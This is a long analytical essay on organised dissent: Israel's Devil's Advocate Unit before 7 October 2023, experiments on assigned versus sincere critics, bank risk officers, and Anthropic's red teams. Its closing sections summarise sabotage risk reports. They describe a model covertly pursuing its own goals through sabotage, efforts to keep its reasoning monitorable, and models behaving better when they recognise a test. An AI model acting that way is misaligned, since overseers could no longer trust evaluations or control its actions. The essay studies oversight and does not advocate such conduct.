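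- Analysts hardly ever wrote "different opinion" memos, the procedure by which anyone who disagreed with Aman's assessment had to tell everyone else.
- Aman had long since stopped using its list of enemy actions that required a warning whatever other explanation they might have.

The unit lost importance partly because Aman's view of its own purpose changed. In 2015 Aman's director, Herzi Halevi, who was the IDF's chief of staff in October 2023, said that the role of intelligence in war had moved from classic warning to supporting forces in combat. Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eran, in *How Did War Warning Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?*, likewise argue that warning of war had gradually ceased to be Aman's organising idea. This change affected the unit because its main job had been to question judgements about war.

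### Four warnings in seven days

On 3 December 2023 the unit's head wrote a letter about what he had done before the attack, and Channel 12, an Israeli broadcaster, later quoted from it. According to The Times of Israel's summary, he described making the same argument on four occasions:

- on 21 September, in a written note;
- on 26 September, in a second note;
- also on 26 September, in a speech at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment session;
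- on 27 September, in a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

He wrote that both notes circulated widely among military and political decision-makers. They challenged the assessment that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. He predicted that Hamas would soon launch a confrontation because it saw the strategic situation changing. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

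The reported passages do not give the date, form or scale of an attack. "Soon" could have meant days or months, and a confrontation could have meant a mass invasion, a raid on one village or rocket fire, as in May 2021. The officer reasoned from Hamas's interests, and the passages do not mention Hamas's military training. He was right that an attack was coming soon, but there is no sign that he foresaw what kind.

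This account comes entirely from a letter that the officer wrote eight weeks after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had given warning. The Times of Israel quotes the letter but not the notes. The Cipher Brief treats the two notes as fact and adds that senior officials ignored them, but it offers no separate evidence. Kuperwasser wrote in 2025 that it was not known whether the unit had disagreed with the researchers about Hamas's intention to act from Gaza. That is surprising if the notes circulated as widely as the officer claimed, although Kuperwasser had left the army long before. An inquiry could settle the point by publishing the notes. If the letter is broadly accurate, the question is why so many recipients did nothing.

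### A belief that every agency shared

The best-supported explanation is that the recipients were already convinced of the opposite. The IDF published parts of its internal inquiry in early 2025. According to Roll's summary, Aman believed that Israel had deterred Hamas and that the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. These assumptions kept officers from correctly interpreting the signs of preparation. The officers had contrary evidence, some of it only hours before the attack, but did not use it to test their beliefs.

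The other agencies agreed with Aman. About two weeks before the attack, the Mossad judged in a paper that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not want a military confrontation, according to Israel National News. Barnea writes that at 3.17 on the morning of the attack, the Shin Bet reported signs of emergency preparations by Hamas but still judged that the group had no interest in escalation.

At almost the same moment, Halevi's bureau chief telephoned him at home and told him that all intelligence officials agreed that Hamas was in its normal routine. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reconstructed the call with the help of officers who knew the army's unpublished investigations. Halevi was uneasy and wrote himself a reminder not to assume that it was nothing. He then listed what Hamas might be planning, including a landing on one beach and an infiltration through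 one tunnel, but not an invasion along the whole front. Even when he was deliberately imagining the worst, he kept to the scale of attack that he and his colleagues thought possible. He and others also held back that night because they feared exposing intelligence sources and provoking Hamas by mistake.

Aman was generally willing to give politicians bad news. Kuperwasser notes that during 2023 it sent them four letters warning that Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, saw Israel as growing weaker. The letters did not include Gaza among the places from which an enemy might attack.

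The shared belief also cancelled the unit's greatest advantage, its ability to bypass the Research Division, because the commanders and ministers who received its papers thought the same as the researchers did. Bypassing the managers responsible for an assessment is of little use unless someone who receives the papers has doubts about it. Barnea argues that political leaders were the first to claim that Hamas was deterred, after the Gaza war of 2014, and that the army then adopted the idea. Bar-Joseph's *Between Two Failures* compares 1973 with 2023 and finds that in both years the internal checks failed and the political leadership did not challenge the assessment.

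This still leaves something to explain, because Israel had created the unit for exactly the situation in which everyone agreed.

### The discounting problem

Al Majalla argues that senior officials had stopped listening to the unit because a team whose job is to contradict a competent intelligence service is bound to be wrong most of the time. An example with invented numbers shows when ignoring such a team is reasonable.

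Suppose the researchers produce 50 assessments, of which 2 are wrong. Before hearing from the unit, a reader should give each assessment a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. If the unit objects to all 50, that chance is still 4 per cent, so the reader learns nothing from the objections. If the unit objects to only 10, including both wrong ones, the chance for each of those 10 rises to 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent.

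| What the unit does | Wrong assessments among those it challenges | Chance that a challenged assessment is wrong | Chance that an unchallenged one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to all 50 | 2 of 50 | 4% | None left unchallenged |
| Objects to 10, including both wrong ones | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0% |
| Objects to 10, including one wrong one | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Objects to 10 drawn at random | 0.4 of 10 on average | 4% | 4% |

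The random draw shows that a unit that objects less often must also have some ability to tell a weak assessment from a sound one. Selective objection also carries a risk. When the unit misses a wrong assessment, as in the third row, readers may trust that assessment more because the unit did not object.

The best unit in the table is still wrong in eight objections out of ten. A unit can therefore do its job well despite a low success rate, which Al Majalla treats as the Devil's Advocate Unit's failing. A unit should be judged by whether the assessments it challenges are more likely to be wrong than the average one. When the subject is war, a 20 per cent chance of error would justify a good deal of checking.

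A constant objector can also inform its readers through its arguments. Most of its 50 papers might be speculative, but a few might identify an assumption nobody has tested, and those would deserve attention however often it objects. In Michael's account, the unit's historians similarly judge it by whether it makes researchers compete over the interpretation and expose their assumptions, not by whether its own assessment proves correct. But this benefit depends on someone reading the papers closely, and a leader who expects another routine objection has little reason to do so.

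Kuperwasser gives a different reason why people stopped paying attention, which is that they knew the unit did not necessarily believe the contrary view it presented. That problem would remain even if the unit chose its targets well, and worst-case papers make it worse because they often describe something the unit thinks unlikely. A commander who opened the note of 21 September could have mistaken a sincere forecast for another exercise. The historians dislike the label "devil's advocate" and prefer "red team", but a change of name would not tell readers which papers reflect the unit's own views. The unit would make that clear by stating in each paper how likely it thinks the scenario is.

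It is unclear how much discounting mattered in September 2023. Neither Kuperwasser nor Al Majalla cites a commander who set the notes aside for this reason, and neither reports how often the unit normally objected. If it usually made its case once and moved on, four presentations in a week should have stood out.

### Motive in one place, evidence in another

The notes would have given little guidance even to a commander who believed them. He could have prepared for rocket fire and felt that he had responded. After the attack, leaders maintained that nobody had warned them of an imminent planned invasion. Harding (2024), in *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*, considers such a warning an impossibly high standard for any intelligence service.

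The army could have taken some useful precautions without knowing when an attack would come. Roll reports that in May 2023 the intelligence officer of Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza front, complained that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was devoting too little effort to Gaza. According to The Cipher Brief, the unit had stopped collecting on Gaza at night and at weekends. A general warning was reason enough to restore that coverage, although only ten days remained before the attack after the debate of 27 September.

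Other parts of the army had the missing detail. In 2022 Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large cross-border attack, which military officials dismissed as "aspirational". On 12 September 2023 Hamas rehearsed the whole operation, three months earlier in the year than its previous exercises. Harding describes a Unit 8200 report on raid training that covered the capture of a mock army post and the taking of 200 to 250 hostages. JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan to take 200* attributes what appears to be the same document to the army's Gaza Division and dates it to 19 September, two days before the Devil's Advocate Unit's first note.

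V, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, also understood the training. According to The Jerusalem Post, she emailed several officers, including the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, to say that it showed an operational and heavily practised plan. One response was that her scenario was "imaginary". On 1 October a junior intelligence officer in the Gaza Division found the raid-training report and saw its importance but, according to Harding, discussed it with more junior people and did not escalate it.

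The two sets of warnings complemented each other. V and her colleagues could describe what Hamas was practising, but their superiors thought Hamas had no wish to carry it out. The head of the Devil's Advocate Unit could explain why Hamas might want to fight, but he did not say how or on what scale. In the passages Channel 12 quoted, he did not connect his argument with Hamas's training.

He may never have seen the reports. A few people cannot read everything a directorate collects, whatever their access. Army sources also told the Israeli broadcaster Kan that Unit 8200 had not sent the report to the highest ranks, and V's emails went to a small circle. Kuperwasser believes that a formal "different opinion" memo would have taken her warning to senior officers and obliged them to respond. Aman had introduced these memos because its officers ignored a lieutenant in Southern Command who gave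 warning before the 1973 war. Nobody published one before 7 October.

A single paper setting out the plan, the rehearsal and the motive would have been much harder to dismiss as vague or imaginary, especially from a unit entitled to send it to every decision-maker. It might still have failed, since officials had already dismissed the plan itself.

### Who has to answer

Kuperwasser describes how the unit could reach the people at the top but mentions no duty for them to reply. Such a duty might have made someone write down why they expected Hamas to stay quiet and what evidence would show otherwise. An episode from the same weeks suggests that a duty to reply would not have been enough.

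About two weeks before the attack, Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas in Gaza. Kuperwasser writes that Aman gave the task to the head of the Palestinian section in the Research Division rather than to the Devil's Advocate Unit. The section head concluded that the assessment should stand. Although Finkelman was a senior commander directly responsible for the border, his reply came from the people whose judgement he had questioned. In the early hours of 7 October, Finkelman told Halevi that everyone he had consulted considered an attack in the coming hours very unlikely.

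The Cipher Brief concludes that agencies should not depend on lone designated contrarians. It recommends training all analysts in structured techniques and, where normal procedures cannot handle dissent, creating a channel for junior staff to write to senior leaders without fear of retaliation. The unit's historians hold that a culture of challenge cannot exist without an institution devoted to it. Aman's experience partly supports the historians' view. Its analysts could already dissent through the "different opinion" memo, but they seldom used it. Structured techniques were also available, but Kuperwasser reports that analysts applied them only sporadically. Nor did they use a red team to consider the situation from Hamas's perspective.

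Finkelman's request for a re-examination was a good occasion for Aman to use its Devil's Advocate Unit. The unit had access to the intelligence and no stake in the existing assessment, and, if its head's letter is accurate, it was already arguing that the assessment was wrong. A rule sending such re-examinations to the unit and requiring the director to answer its findings in writing would have required almost no extra resources.

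## Experiments on assigned dissent and studies of reporting lines

Nobody can test whether Israel's commanders would have listened to a different Devil's Advocate Unit in September 2023, but researchers can give the same problem to many small groups and assign a critic to only some of them. In most such experiments, an assigned critic improves the group's decision, but a person who sincerely disagrees helps more. The effect of a critic's place in the hierarchy is harder to study in a laboratory. Some of the most detailed figures come from American banks around the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks with strong risk officers tended to fare better, although the evidence on reporting lines comes from only 13 banks.

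### Assigned critics compared with none

Most of the experiments compare three ways of reaching a decision. In devil's advocacy, part of the group attacks a proposed plan and its assumptions. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. In the consensus approach, the group talks until its members agree.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a 1986 laboratory study of strategic decisions. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decisions, which matters in a company where the same people have to carry them out.

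Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the source of the improvement by comparing each group's work with the average quality of what its members produced individually. The groups with organised conflict did significantly better than that average, but the consensus groups did not. The consensus groups apparently made poor use of what their more capable members knew.

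According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Some of this research used a different baseline, in which an expert makes a recommendation and nobody opposes it. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* reports that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had both outperformed that approach too. The comparison is relevant to an AI developer whose technical staff recommend a release to executives with nobody present to argue against it.

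It is less clear which technique is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which final-year business students and experienced managers played a business simulation. Dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long term than either devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants liked it best, contrary to earlier experiments. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. They also divided the groups by how complex their members' thinking was, leaving about six for each combination of technique and thinking style. With so few groups, and different outcomes measured in each study, this evidence gives little reason to choose one technique over another.

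Organised criticism also differs from ordinary conflict at work. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse, though this is a correlation and may arise because failing teams argue more. The benefits in the laboratory came from a short, structured exchange, so they give managers no reason to expect the same from encouraging people to quarrel.

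### Why sincere dissent does better

The early experiments did not show whether it matters that the critic is acting. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes a design that isolates this. Each participant considers how much compensation to award in a case and reads arguments that she believes come from three other people, but that the experimenters wrote in advance. She learns on the first ballot that two of the others share her preference for a low award. The third, person B, either also agrees or argues for a high award.

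When B disagrees, the participant learns either that this is B's true opinion or that the experimenter asked B to play devil's advocate. B makes the same arguments in both cases, so any difference in the participant's reaction must come from what she believes about B. Afterwards she lists her thoughts about the case. The researchers count them and separate her own ideas from paraphrases of other people or the case materials.

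The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran several experiments comparing devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. An early one suggested that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view and did not get them to think in new directions, as sincere dissent can.

That study had left the advocate's real opinion unknown, which might have explained the weak effect. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore tested three kinds of advocate: one whose opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the position he had to argue, and one known to disagree with it. They measured not only people's thoughts but also the number and quality of the solutions they proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates.

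The most useful comparison for red team designers is with the advocate who believed his assigned position. He was sincere and his audience knew it, but he was still less effective than someone who disagreed without being assigned to. Being assigned the role seems to be enough to weaken the challenge. This gives some experimental support to Richard Haass's suspicion that the CIA's Red Cell would have worried officials more without its name.

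Nemeth offers an explanation in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger can free other people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. A person who truly believes something different also stimulates listeners' thinking. Listeners can't have a real argument with someone who is pretending, because they can't change his mind or find out why he holds a view that he may not hold.

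If that is right, an assigned critic can break the appearance of unanimity but gives listeners less reason to reconsider. This would reconcile Nemeth's results with the earlier ones, since an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than a sincere one. De Dreu and Weingart cite other evidence for the value of real disagreement, a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began.

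All of this research studies brief sessions among people with little at stake. An employee who sincerely objects to her company's next release risks her standing with colleagues and perhaps her promotion, so she may keep quiet. In Nemeth's experiments, the dissenter always speaks because the experimenters scripted the role. The experiments therefore measure how well sincere dissent works once someone has voiced it, but an organisation's harder problem may be getting anyone to voice it.

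### Whom to put on the team

These findings suggest staffing a worst-case team with people who are already worried, much like the proposal in the CIA's 1974 memo. But members of a permanent team of this kind may worry about only one danger and have nothing to offer on the others, and readers will discount even a sincere objection if it is the same every time.

A sponsor who selects only believers can also determine the team's answer in advance, as the outside advisers did with Team B. A better arrangement would be a small permanent staff who know how to investigate and write, and who look for sincere dissenters on each question. If an engineer thinks a safeguard will fail, the team should help her make the argument and bring her to the meeting. Nemeth's evidence suggests that executives will think harder about her objection if they hear it from her than from a designated critic.

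When everyone agrees, a role-played challenge is weaker than sincere dissent would be, but the older experiments suggest it is still worth having, provided the red team is open about how much it believes its own argument.

There is less evidence from people at work. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning, rather than students, and followed them over time, but the managers made their decisions in a laboratory. Most American intelligence agencies did not systematically track whether structured techniques improved their analysis, so they cannot supply the missing evidence either.

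### Risk officers at 72 American banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a similar problem to a red team's, since she has to persuade colleagues to give up something profitable because of a loss that may never happen. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks that gave this officer more standing suffered smaller extreme losses. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded six things, mostly from company filings:

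- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

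Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six measures into a single index, using a statistical method to choose the weights that best capture how the measures vary together. Some of the pay figures are estimates, because companies had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that any other risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7 per cent. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between banks, was associated with about 11 per cent lower tail risk.

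JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo scored well above average and Citigroup below it, which fits how they fared in the crisis. But Wachovia also scored above average, and it had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. It is also unclear whether strong risk officers kept their banks out of the worst investments. Banks with a higher index held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but this result disappeared once the researchers allowed for a curved relationship between a bank's size and its holdings.

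### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

A bank's culture could explain both its risk officer's standing and its losses. For example, a bank that has always been careful might have an index of 0.9 and tail risk of 3 per cent, while one that has always been aggressive might have an index of 0.4 and tail risk of 6 per cent. Comparing the two would suggest that a strong risk officer halves tail risk. But promoting the second bank's risk officer might change nothing, because the people who run the bank would still want to take risks.

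A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer because it has more need of one. A simple comparison would then understate what she achieves.

Ellul and Yerramilli tested these explanations by looking at what banks did after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. If banks matched their risk officers to their risks, those with the worst losses should have strengthened their controls most. But the banks with above-median tail risk in 1998 had a lower index over the following decade than the others, and their index rose no faster. This fits the idea that a bank's culture is hard to change and shapes both its controls and how much risk it takes.

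The researchers then tried to remove the effect of culture by comparing each bank with itself. In simplified form, their equation was:

tail risk this year = β × index last year + other characteristics of the bank + a fixed amount for that bank + a fixed amount for that year

The fixed amount for each bank accounts for anything about it that stays the same, including a permanently cautious culture. The coefficient β measures how a bank's tail risk changes after its own index changes, and it was negative. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a 13 per cent fall in tail risk, which would reduce an average loss of 4.7 per cent on the worst days to about 4.1 per cent.

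However, few banks can have moved by a full standard deviation on their own, because lasting differences between banks, together with common trends and other measured characteristics, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the index.

A fixed amount also cannot account for changes in a bank's culture. After a frightening year, a chief executive might both promote the risk officer and order the traders to cut back, and the effect of the order would then be attributed to the promotion. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, since a later change in one bank's culture should not affect its peers' earlier decisions. The index was still linked to lower risk.

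This test is reasonable but not decisive. Banks of similar size also faced the same 1999 law, which loosened restrictions on their business and could have affected their later risks in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

The study did not establish which part of the index mattered. When the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight were measured separately, oversight seemed to account for most of the association with lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans in the crisis. In the longer comparison of each bank with itself, neither measure was statistically significant alone. The title alone probably achieves little, since every bank in the sample had someone in the role by 2008.

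### Thirteen banks and a reporting line

The main index leaves out the risk officer's reporting line. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied it directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They began with 372 American banks but could establish the reporting line for only 85 of the larger ones. In 2006, the chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement.

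The researchers measured each bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in this smaller sample lost 26 per cent. They also measured its profit over 2007 and 2008 as a percentage of shareholders' equity at the end of 2006. They adjusted for the bank's size, capital, loans and other characteristics.

| Compared with the 72 other banks | Officer reported to the board (7 banks) | Officer reported to the chief executive (6 banks) |
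|---|---|---|
| Share return | 24 percentage points higher | 28 percentage points lower |
| Profit as a percentage of equity | About 10 points higher | About 17 points lower |

These differences are statistically significant and very large. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive pursuing growth may give a risk officer's warnings too little attention, and they recommend that both report to the board.

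With six or seven banks in each group, though, one unusual bank can substantially change a group's average return. If one bank in the group of six had lost 90 per cent of its value for unrelated reasons, instead of 20 per cent, the group's average return would be about 12 percentage points lower. The pattern held when the researchers used other measures of performance and other controls, but these checks mostly reuse the same 13 banks.

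The cautious-bank problem is also worse here. A board that asks to hear from the risk officer directly probably already worries about risk. The data cover reporting lines in a single year, so Aebi and his colleagues could not compare a bank with itself before and after a change. They looked for another way to isolate the effect of the reporting line, as Ellul and Yerramilli had tried to do for their index, but found no valid one.

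In the full sample, banks with more independent directors, or more directors from banking and insurance, tended to do worse in the crisis, although not in every version of the analysis. The researchers suggest that before the crisis these boards had pushed their banks to earn more for shareholders by taking risks that later went wrong. A risk officer's direct line to the board is of little use if the board itself wants the bank to take more risk.

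Their results on risk committees also suggest that attention matters. Having a dedicated committee was associated with worse returns, but each additional meeting a year was associated with better ones. In the main version of the analysis, the two effects cancel out at between six and seven meetings a year, while the average committee met about four times. Only about 20 of the banks had such a committee, so the exact threshold means little. Still, a committee that seldom meets may reassure people without checking much.

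A strong risk officer can also be expensive. Aebi and his colleagues warn that a bank that restrains itself in good years may earn less than its rivals and have trouble explaining this to investors. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for such a penalty and found that, outside the crisis years, banks with a higher index had neither better nor worse share returns.

### From students and banks to AI developers

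The experiments probably apply more to a single meeting at an AI developer than to a permanent team. Executives deciding on a release are a small group considering a proposal, like the laboratory groups, and there is no obvious reason why a sincere objection should stimulate engineers less than it does students. But the laboratory groups had no investors waiting for the product, no rival about to release its own, and no history with their critic. At a developer, these pressures would probably reduce the effect of both assigned and sincere dissent.

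The banks are closer to AI developers in other ways. They are large companies where the people who earn the money have more influence than those who warn about losses, and where the dangerous outcome is rare. However, a bank's share price falls when its bets go wrong, so its owners have a reason to want a strong risk officer. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. An AI developer's board may therefore have less reason to listen to its red team than a bank's board had to listen to its risk officer, and a direct reporting line might achieve less.

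A chief risk officer is usually an executive who runs a department and has staff, data and often a say in how much risk traders may take. A junior red team without these would gain little from reporting to the board. Ellul and Yerramilli's index is a better guide for a developer than the reporting line alone, because it combines the officer's rank and pay with how often a board committee meets and how well its members understand the subject.

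Research on safety staff inside technology companies has relied heavily on interviews. Interviews like those Ren and her colleagues held in China can identify obstacles, but they cannot show whether a different reporting line would have changed a decision. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison like the one between banks.

A single developer could study how dissent affects its own decisions. Before and after a red team presents its findings, each executive could write down what she intends to decide and how likely she thinks serious harm is. For lower-stakes reviews, the company could choose at random whether a sincere dissenter or an assigned critic presents the opposing case. After a few dozen reviews, it would have some evidence of whether either changes executives' minds.

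## Anthropic: the Frontier Red Team and the internal review of risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has red teams of both kinds. Its Frontier Red Team is a testing team that measures what malicious users could do with Claude. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team is a challenge team that attacks the company's arguments that its models are safe. Both appear to have influenced the company, but neither has the authority to stop a release. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether to release a model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards.

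### A testing team with a policy home

Logan Graham has led the Frontier Red Team since November 2022, after two years as a special adviser to the British prime minister. In a CV on the US Congress's website, Graham says he built the first system for testing whether the most advanced AI models might threaten national security. A Wall Street Journal article from late 2024 put the team at 11 people, according to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Graham's CV, which appears to date from 2025, mentions 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors.

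The team's results often show a trend. Anthropic publicly reported the team's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of a set of computer-security puzzles within five attempts. The company's best model a year earlier had solved about 5 per cent. Executives can see from such a result that a danger is growing.

Anthropic originally placed the Frontier Red Team in its policy organisation. On 11 March 2026 it moved the team, along with the two teams that study Claude's effects on society and the economy, into the Anthropic Institute, a new unit for studying the risks of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder, runs the institute as head of public benefit. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that the company planned to enlarge all three teams.

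The team's exact reporting line is unclear. Two Anthropic job advertisements still online in April and May, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* and *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, placed the team in the policy organisation, but they may have been out of date. The team's current size is also uncertain, because Anthropic's web page *Frontier Red Team* gave no headcount in November 2026.

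The team's work now goes well beyond checking whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to its blog, the team let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and measured how much Claude helped staff program a robot dog. The team also offers to search open-source software for security flaws. This work may make the world safer, but it takes time that the team could spend challenging Anthropic's decisions.

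### What the policy home gives and costs

Clark is a strong sponsor because, as a co-founder, he is outranked by few people at the company. The team is outside the research and product departments, so the managers whose models it tests presumably do not set its pay.

The team also has a public voice and access to governments. According to his CV, Graham frequently briefs allied governments and the media. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, reports that he asked for common rules across the industry in July 2026. Revell also links the team's warning that models could hack devices and steal money to the launch of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic tries to get powerful security tools to defenders before attackers have them. If the team's findings did prompt the programme, the team influenced who got access to a capability and when.

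The disadvantage is the team's distance from release decisions. Unlike the sponsor of the US Navy's submarine red team, Clark has no power under Anthropic's published policy to order corrections, and the policy does not mention the Frontier Red Team. In its job advertisements, Anthropic promises recruits that the team's work will inform decisions "at the highest levels of the company" and shape product, safeguards and training. This may be true, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a finding threatens a launch. On its own page, the team describes its audience as decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

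Placing the team within the policy organization also invites the suspicion that its warnings are publicity. The headline of *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) also describes the team as "burnishing the company’s reputation for safety". A frightening finding can make a model sound impressive and its developer sound responsible. The team has also studied the cyber capabilities of a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, and published the results. Warnings about competitors can help a company that is lobbying for rules.

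Publicity can nevertheless strengthen a red team, because a company that has publicly called a model dangerous will find it harder to release that model without safeguards. Outsiders can judge the warnings better by looking for cases where one worked to Anthropic's disadvantage. The best-known case is from February 2025.

### The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Five members of the Frontier Red Team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received results suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. The results came from a controlled trial, which normally compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. The five studied the data for hours in their hotel room but could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic postponed the release by ten days.

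This is TIME magazine's account, as the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya relays it. It establishes who first heard the news, but it leaves out most of what happened next:

| Question | What the account gives |
|---|---|
| Who was told? | Five members of the red team. It does not say when the chief executive or anyone else outside the team heard. |
| Who decided to delay? | "Anthropic". It names no person. |
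| On what evidence? | One alarming trial result, which hours of analysis did not settle. |
| What ended the delay? | It does not say whether the team ran new tests, reinterpreted the old ones or added a safeguard. |

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy, are the most likely people to have made the decision, since it would fall to them under the current policy. The policy in force at the time also favoured a delay. Since October 2024 it had required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from dangerous capabilities, whereas previously the company had relied on tests specified in advance. If the team could not interpret its own result, the company could not honestly make that case until the doubt was resolved.

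The finding delayed a release by ten days, which suggests that a testing team can get executives' attention quickly, at least when the danger is as easy to grasp as a biological weapon. But a ten-day delay is a minor step compared with cancelling or redesigning a model, even if Hvylya calls it an eternity for a company at the frontier. The episode does not show what Anthropic would have done if the result had remained ambiguous for three months.

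The account also comes from people with an interest in how it sounds. *Behind my first TIME cover*, by the TIME journalist Booth, describes three days at Anthropic's headquarters and nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers. A year after the scare, Graham recalled it as "a fun and interesting day". Publishing the trial result, the names of the people who approved the delay and their reasons for ending it would make the case much more informative.

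### Alignment Stress-Testing and the pilot sabotage report

The Alignment Stress-Testing team has a narrower task. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial run of the kind of safety argument it expected to need for more capable models. The argument addressed the risk of sabotage, in which a model with access to important systems pursues its own goals and makes a later catastrophe more likely. It focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began.

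Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for the Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a second review.

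Both groups of reviewers saw evidence left out of the public report and took part in several rounds of revision. They then stated in writing how confident they were in the report's conclusions. Both accepted the report's overall risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and suggested improvements for later reports. The authors did not accept every criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus.

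Bowman and colleagues describe two results of the drafting and review:

- They substantially revised their threat models, the accounts of how a model might cause harm.
- Anthropic changed some of its practices, including how it trained models, so that a model's written reasoning would better reflect how it reached its answer and would be easier to monitor.

It isn't possible to say how much of this was due to the internal team. Bowman and colleagues credit the whole process, and METR's follow-up questions had helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about how its training might make reasoning harder to monitor. Still, a change in training is a more substantial result than most challenge teams can show, and no comparable change is on record for the CIA's Red Cell.

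The format also avoids a problem that weakened Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit, whose readers did not know whether it believed its own papers. Ziegler and Hubinger signed their review and gave their actual view. They criticised parts of the argument but endorsed the conclusion, so a reader has reason to think they would have objected to the conclusion if they had disagreed with it.

The stakes were low, however. Opus 4 was already in use, so the two reviewers' criticism could not delay its release, and Anthropic did not have to decide whether to give up revenue because of it. Anthropic (2025) also stated that its policy did not yet require such a report, because the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. The reviewers worked for the company whose argument they were criticizing, but they had some protection against having their review softened, because METR (2025) read unredacted versions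 of both their draft and the report.

### The 2026 risk reports

Anthropic made risk reports a regular requirement in February 2026. Whereas the documents it publishes with each new model focus on that model, a risk report covers the company's activities as a whole, including some models that only its own staff use. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gave four ratings:

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
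|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and development | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

METR's reviews of this year's reports were more critical than its review of the pilot. In March, METR (2026) examined a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's tests were. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence than it seems.

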